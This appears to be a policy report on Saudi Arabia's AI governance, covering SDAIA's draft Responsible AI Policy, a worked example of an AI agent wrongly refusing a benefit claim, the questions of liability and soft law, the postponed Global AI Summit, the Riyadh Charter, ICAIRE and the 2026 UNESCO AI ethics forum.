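Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes four risk tiers in the draft policy, which are critical, high, limited and minimal. The policy would ban the release of critical-risk systems and delay the release of high-risk ones until SDAIA had accredited their safety reports and test results. The accreditation requirement would be the biggest change from the principles, under which SDAIA has no power to delay a launch. It would also give SDAIA a lot of work. If the high-risk tier is broad,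 companies could wait a long time for approval, and SDAIA would have to assess its own systems along with everyone else's.

The draft has several other parts:

- **Registration.** Private organisations that develop, operate or deploy AI would have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificate every year, according to Digital Policy Alert. The duty doesn't extend to public bodies.
- **Ethics labels.** Organisations would get labels that reflect how mature their compliance is, much like the existing badges.
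- **Audits.** High-risk systems would need them.
- **A sandbox.** Developers could test systems and have them certified under controlled conditions.
- **Internal staff.** Each organisation would need an evaluator to review its systems and an AI office that reports to SDAIA, as Digital Policy Alert notes. It would also have to keep records of each system's whole life and protect children from harm.
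- **Design.** Developers would have to build in privacy, transparency and safety from the start, and embed watermarks, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The draft provides for penalties, but only vaguely. SDAIA could suspend critical and high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against providers that don't comply. The published summaries don't mention fines, and the legal basis for them is unclear. SDAIA can fine companies over personal data because a royal decree gave it that power, but a policy that SDAIA issues by itself might not be enough to authorize fines.

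### A wrongly refused benefit

Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to decide income support claims. A widow applies, and the agent counts her late husband's salary as her income and refuses her without anyone reviewing the case.

| | Before the refusal | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Principles (non-binding) | Assess the system if it is high-risk; have people oversee high-impact decisions | Explain the decision to her; log and deal with her complaint |
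| Risk framework (non-binding) | Score the risk of wrong refusals; add safeguards; decide formally whether to launch | Report the incident; find the cause; review the score |
| Responsible AI Policy (draft) | If high-risk, get SDAIA's accreditation before release | Record the incident and its lessons; cover it in a safety report if high-risk; SDAIA may suspend the system |

The protection she gets before the harm depends mostly on whether the agent counts as high-risk. It should, since a wrong answer could leave her without money for food. But the principles give no examples of high-risk systems, and the summaries of the draft policy don't explain how SDAIA would decide which systems qualify. The draft would have SDAIA publish a register of systems by risk level. If the register put benefit decisions in the limited tier, the ministry could launch the agent without accreditation.

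The framework's score depends on how the ministry words the question. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 claims a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If the ministry asks how likely a given applicant is to be wrongly refused, the probability is 0.01%, which is rare. With high impact, the score is 1 × 3 = 3, or medium. If the ministry asks how likely the agent is to wrongly refuse anyone that year, a wrong refusal is near-certain, because about ten would be expected. The score is then 4 × 3 = 12, or high. The second question fits the framework better, since the framework tells organisations to consider how widely they use a system, but a ministry in a hurry to launch would have a reason to prefer the first.

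A human check might have caught the mistake. Both the principles and the government guideline on generative AI call for one, so a ministry that followed SDAIA's advice would not have let the agent refuse her without human review. But the reviewer would have to examine each case properly. An official who approves several hundred refusals a day may soon stop reading them, and the framework lists over-reliance on AI as a risk.

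Most of the duties that apply after the refusal are meant to fix the system, and few help her directly. The draft policy would require the ministry to record the incident and learn from it. According to Digital Policy Alert, organisations would also send SDAIA periodic safety reports on high-risk systems. The principles come closest to helping her, because they call for an explanation and a way to complain, but she can't enforce them. None of the three is known to give her a right to a new decision or to back payments. To seek either, she would have to complain to the ministry and then go to the administrative courts, as she would if a clerk had refused her. The data protection law might also help her correct the salary record.

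Suspending the agent could even make things worse for other people. If the ministry has moved its claims staff to other work, switching off the agent stops correct payments as well as wrong refusals. A sensible plan would keep enough staff to take over, and that provision belongs in the framework's first and fourth steps.

### Who is responsible for an agent's mistake?

In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Moving from Adopting AI Standards to Shaping Them* (2026), SDAIA maintained that an AI system is never legally responsible and that responsibility stays with the developer and the organisation operating it. This position is right, but limited. It means a ministry can't tell a person affected by a decision that the computer made it and nobody is to blame.

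It doesn't settle how the developer and the operator should share the blame. If the agent misread a correct record, the developer looks more responsible. If the ministry gave it an outdated record, or removed the human check to save money, the ministry does. Often both will have contributed. A third party may also have supplied the agent's language model without knowing anything about benefits. The 2023 principles hold anyone involved with a system responsible, which would include that supplier. SDAIA's more recent statement names only two parties, and a statement to a newspaper doesn't bind a court.

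Contracts will probably settle much of this. Under the framework, the ministry could pass some of the financial risk to its supplier but would keep its duty to govern the system properly. From the widow's point of view, this is the right arrangement, because she dealt with the ministry and may never learn who built the agent.

Proving what happened will also be difficult, because an agent may not make the same mistake twice. The ministry therefore needs a record of what the agent saw and did at the time, which the draft policy's record-keeping duties would help provide. Security rules would also matter if an outsider had tampered with the agent. In summer 2026 the National Cybersecurity Authority consulted on guidelines that cover AI agents, but these too are guidelines rather than rules.

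### Does guidance change anything?

CMS reviewed Saudi Arabia's AI documents to see which are binding and concluded that the country prefers "soft law", meaning official standards without legal force, to legislation. Later documents mostly fit this pattern, including the expressly non-binding guide to AI adoption for technology companies that the Communications, Space and Technology Commission published in July 2026. Abdulrahman Al-Habib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, told Al-Eqtisadiah in September that the kingdom had developed more than 12 tools for governing AI.

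One objection is that advice without penalties changes little, because the organisations most likely to follow it are the careful ones that needed it least. Good evidence of the guidance's effect would be a list of systems that ministries or companies had changed, delayed or dropped because of it. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework with 45 Public and Private* (2026) reports that 150 specialists from 45 organisations came to a forum on the risk framework, but neither attendance figures nor a count of documents can show whether the guidance had such an effect.

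Defenders of guidance can reply that it is a first step towards binding rules. Gowling WLG expects the framework's ideas about accountability to shape later decisions on enforcement and liability, and the draft policy partly supports this view. It keeps the four risk levels of 2023 as four tiers and the badges as labels. Registration, which was optional, would become compulsory for private organisations, and every organisation would have to appoint an evaluator, the successor to the in-house assessor. Companies that took the principles seriously in 2023 would have much less to do if SDAIA adopted the policy.

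The data protection law's false start is also a reason not to rush. AI changes faster than data protection does, and SDAIA can revise a guide much more easily than the government can revise a law. In the meantime, a ministry can make the guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

This defence works better for companies than for the state. The draft would require companies to register, but not public bodies, and a ministry is unlikely to write a contract that penalises itself. The draft AI-First Policy would also push ministries to use more AI. If SDAIA finalised that policy first, more people could be refused by a ministry, as the widow was, before any binding AI rule covered that ministry.

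## The Global AI Summit and SDAIA's work with international bodies

SDAIA has organised the Global AI Summit (GAIN) three times since 2020. The crown prince, who chairs SDAIA, is the summit's patron. Its usual guests are ministers, technology executives, researchers and policymakers, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026* (2025).

Governments have held a separate series of AI summits since 2023, beginning at Bletchley Park in England. At those meetings, diplomats agree on a text and states endorse it. At the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, SDAIA sets the programme, and the results are mostly agreements between organisations and documents prepared by SDAIA or a partner. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, includes the Riyadh summit in its online catalogue of AI policies. The entry, *Global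 AI Summit* (2025), classes it as a major event and as non-binding.

### The first three editions

The slogan has stayed close to "AI for the good of humanity" throughout.

| Edition | Dates | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21–22 October 2020, online | National Strategy for Data and AI |
| Second | 13–15 September 2022 | Draft AI Ethics Principles; Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration |
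| Third | 10–12 September 2024 | Riyadh Charter on AI; agreement with UNESCO on a research centre |
| Fourth | 7–9 September 2027, moved from 15–17 September 2026 | |

The 2022 edition came closest to producing a declaration by states. Members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, a Riyadh-based body that includes Nigeria, Pakistan and Morocco, adopted the Riyadh AI Call for Action at the summit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. They signed as members of the organisation, so the text doesn't commit the summit's other guests.

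SDAIA's figures for the 2024 summit are forecasts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *GAIN Summit in Riyadh to Showcase Global Experiences on AI Use* gave a forecast of more than 300 speakers. An SDAIA release published the day before the opening, PR Newswire's *Saudi Arabia's landmark Global AI Summit to address harnessing AI* (2024), forecast over 450 speakers from more than 100 countries, 150 sessions, and more than 70 agreements and memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding often commits neither side to spend anything, so even a confirmed total of 70 would be weak evidence of what the summit achieved.

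### Why SDAIA moved the fourth edition

The fourth edition would have been the main event of the Year of AI. On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before it was due to open, SDAIA postponed it to September 2027. According to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026), the summit's international partners had asked for more consultation on the programme because AI was developing so fast. This is plausible, since a programme drafted in 2025 would have looked dated by the original opening date, but a year's delay doesn't solve the problem because AI will have changed again by September 2027.

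The US-Israeli war with Iran is the obvious alternative explanation. It had disrupted conferences in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar earlier in the year, according to *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks* (Azhari, Maccioni and colleagues, 2026). In March, the Saudi cabinet condemned Iranian attacks on the kingdom at the same meeting where it named 2026 the Year of AI, according to Argaam's *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 'Year of AI'* (2026).

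The attacks got worse in the autumn. Yemen's Iran-aligned Houthi movement hit targets including Aramco's headquarters and Riyadh's airport, and killed at least 18 people. On 19 October the organisers of the Future Investment Initiative, the kingdom's main investment conference, called off that month's meeting. *Saudi Arabia sets October 2027 date for next iteration of flagship FII* (Essaid, 2026) reports that it will now take place in October 2027. *Saudi Arabia postpones UN World Data Forum and Saudi Statistics Forum* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the UN World Data Forum has also moved to 2027.

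The AI summit is hard to put in the same group because SDAIA moved it before the autumn attacks, and other technology events went ahead in the meantime. DeepFest, an AI event, ran alongside the LEAP technology fair in early September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day* (2026). UNESCO's forum on AI ethics met in Riyadh in the week first planned for the summit. If security had been the only concern, SDAIA would have had reason to move the forum too.

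On the other hand, a summit that depends on foreign chief executives may be more sensitive to a war than a UN meeting is. SDAIA would also have had to run two large international events in one week, which might have been reason enough to move one. No report connects the summit's postponement to the conflict.

### The Riyadh Charter, from launch to result

The Riyadh Charter on AI is a useful test of what the summit leads to, because several later steps are on record:

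1. **Launch.** SDAIA presented the charter at the September 2024 summit, together with the Saudi national commission for education, culture and science.
2. **Approval.** In March 2025, 53 member countries of the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization approved it at a meeting of the organisation's executive council, according to ICESCO, as the organisation is known.
3. **A plan to carry it out.** SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, and ICESCO's director-general later signed an agreement to put the charter into practice, as MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA and ICESCO Move to Activate Riyadh Charter on AI* reported. It covers joint projects, and Zawya adds training and support for national AI skills.

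The record ends with that agreement, and no country is yet known to have changed a law, turned down a supplier or altered an AI system because of the charter. Approval came quickly, within six months, probably because principles are easy to approve.

The charter's principles, as listed by MEA Tech Watch, cover all seven of SDAIA's own AI Ethics Principles in slightly different words, with transparency and accountability merged into one. SDAIA seems to have turned its domestic guidance into a text that dozens of other governments have approved.

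### UNESCO's recommendation and the Riyadh centre

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the first global standard on the subject. Governments are supposed to apply it and report on their progress, but it is not a treaty, and they face no penalty for failing to do so. The recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and SDAIA's principles contain the same prohibition.

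The International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) is Saudi Arabia's main institution for this work. The government approved its creation in July 2023, and UNESCO's General Conference made it a Category 2 centre that November, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status* (2023). A Category 2 centre works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of UNESCO, which has no duty to fund it. On the first day of the 2024 summit, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the centre signed the agreement that put this status into effect.

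The cabinet approved ICAIRE's statute on 4 August 2026, two days before SDAIA moved the summit. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center* describes 23 articles, which give the centre legal personality, financial and administrative independence, and the right to open branches abroad. Its work is to support research, encourage discussion of AI ethics, make recommendations and train people, and it can operate in all UNESCO member states. Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute* calls the approval a procedural step. That seems right, because Saudipedia's *International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE)* (2024) already credited the centre with the same legal status.

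SDAIA still has a lot of influence over ICAIRE, although the centre is formally independent. Al-Ghamdi signed the 2024 agreement both as SDAIA's president and as chairman of ICAIRE's board, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center*. The centre's public work has included a session with two other UNESCO-backed AI centres at the 2024 summit and, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights ethical AI at UNESCO week* (2025), an online session on deepfakes with SDAIA in October 2025. These are reasonable activities for an ethics centre, but a study that found fault with a Saudi government system would be much better evidence of its independence.

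### The September 2026 forum

UNESCO holds the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI to help governments carry out its 2021 recommendation. SDAIA sent an official to the third forum, in Thailand, and organised the fourth with UNESCO and ICAIRE in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026.

Reports of who came vary widely. Before the event, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* repeated the Saudi state news agency's claim that participants would represent 194 countries. UNESCO has 194 members, so the figure may describe who was entitled to attend. During the forum, an SDAIA official told Joudah that more than 25 ministers had come. The agency's count of about 60 "ministers and international representatives" is compatible with that, because it includes people who aren't ministers. Xinhua's Arabic service put total participation at 1,200, with more than 100 speakers.

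The forum did produce a text. A closed session of ministers adopted a joint declaration on 15 September, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), a Senegalese news agency report that draws on the Saudi one. The declaration calls for:

- continued use of the 2021 recommendation as a common framework
- more help from UNESCO for countries writing national AI strategies
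- attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and to unequal access to AI infrastructure
- cooperation between governments, companies, universities and civil society on problems that cross borders

The report describes no deadlines or duties. It also doesn't list the countries that adopted the text, so it is hard to hold any particular government to that text.

Al-Ghamdi also said at the forum that Saudi Arabia had accredited more than 12,000 AI specialists and experts, a figure that the national strategy had lacked. That would be about 60% of the 2030 target if SDAIA counts specialists the same way in both figures.

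### The OECD, the UN and the safety summits

Saudi Arabia is not a member of the OECD, but in June 2019, two months before King Salman created SDAIA, it joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing AI principles drawn from the OECD's. In August 2025 the Saudi national contact point added the summit and ICAIRE to the OECD's catalogue. *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (OECD, 2025) calls the centre "the lighthouse for ethical AI", wording that seems to come from the contact point rather than the OECD. A catalogue entry reports a policy and doesn't mean that the OECD has approved it. It is also separate from membership of the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's forum for governments working on AI, where SDAIA's role is unclear.

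SDAIA's work with the UN has mostly concerned training and institutions. It planned a consultation on AI governance with the UN and ICESCO for the 2024 summit. Riyadh later hosted a meeting on a UN-backed network of centres that would help developing countries build AI skills. The network's members expected to adopt its charter at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Saudi Gazette, but it is unclear whether they did.

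The UN's newer bodies could matter more. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue was launched in New York on 25 September 2025 (European Union, 2025). SDAIA's contribution to either is unclear.

Saudi Arabia, 27 other countries and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI safety summit in November 2023. Saudi Arabia also joined the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, grew out of the Bletchley meeting. Its January 2025 edition lists an SDAIA representative on the advisory panel that governments nominated. Panel members commented on drafts, but independent researchers decided the report's content.

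After Seoul, the summits turned towards investment and adoption, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Saudi Arabia endorsed the New Delhi Declaration along with 87 other countries and organisations, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*. Saudi officials linked the declaration to Vision 2030, which was easier because it focused on growth rather than catastrophic risk.

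### Ethics, development and the most advanced models

Researchers worry that the most capable AI systems, which they call frontier models, could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or act outside human control. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from these models.

The Riyadh forum addressed the subject less directly. Al-Ghamdi acknowledged concerns about the rapid development of advanced AI and proposed addressing them through UNESCO's principles, workable policies, risk management tools and stronger institutions. Xinhua's Arabic service reported that Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, spoke of growing worries about AI safety and oversight of AI's increasing capabilities. But the reported parts of the declaration are mainly about ethics, development and access. They don't cover which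 tests a developer should run on a frontier model, who should see the results or when a government should stop a release.

The 2021 recommendation can't fill that gap by itself. UNESCO's members adopted it a year before ChatGPT came out and wrote it for AI in general. A ministry could follow it carefully when choosing software for schools and still not know how to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

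This matters for Saudi Arabia because xAI plans to train some of its Grok models at the site it is developing with Humain. SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy would let it hold back high-risk systems, but it is unclear whether this power would cover a model trained in Saudi Arabia and released elsewhere. Saudi Arabia was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, which first met in November 2024. The kingdom's clearest commitments on frontier risk are therefore those it made at Bletchley and Seoul, in texts whose drafting other governments led.

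### Influence or reputation?

SDAIA argued in Asharq Al-Awsat in 2026 that Saudi Arabia was moving from adopting AI standards to shaping them. The best evidence is the Riyadh Charter, which brings SDAIA's principles to 53 countries. ICAIRE also gives Saudi Arabia a permanent place in UNESCO's work, and Al-Ghamdi had a chance to influence the September declaration as co-chair of the ministerial session.

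The claim is weaker outside the Islamic world. The declaration builds on a recommendation that UNESCO's members had adopted five years earlier, and it is not known which parts, if any, Saudi Arabia proposed. UNESCO's praise for Saudi Arabia doesn't show that the country has gained influence over the rules either. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia praised by UNESCO for achievements in artificial intelligence* cites a rise in Saudi AI publications from 4,100 in 2019 to 10,500 in 2023, which shows growth in research.

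Critics see hosting such events as a way to gain respectability. Human Rights Watch and other groups have long accused Saudi Arabia of using sport and entertainment to draw attention away from repression, and the same argument applies to a forum on AI ethics. Guests seem to believe that their attendance helps the host, since many executives pulled out of the Future Investment Initiative in October 2018 after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

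Saudi officials treat hosting events as an achievement in itself, which supports part of the critics' case. The culture minister said hosting UNESCO's AI ethics forum reflected the kingdom's advanced position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*. Hassan's (2026) *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* reports a similar claim by ICAIRE.

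The work can still be useful even if prestige is one of the motives. Governments everywhere host conferences partly for prestige, and an African country that gets help with its AI strategy benefits whatever the host's motives were. The criticism is strongest where Saudi practice could conflict with the texts. UNESCO recommends against mass surveillance, yet the Saudi data protection law lets security agencies use personal data without consent or a judge's approval. If SDAIA persuaded the government to narrow that exemption and cited UNESCO's recommendation as the reason, it would have a strong answer to its critics, because the state would be giving up some of its power.
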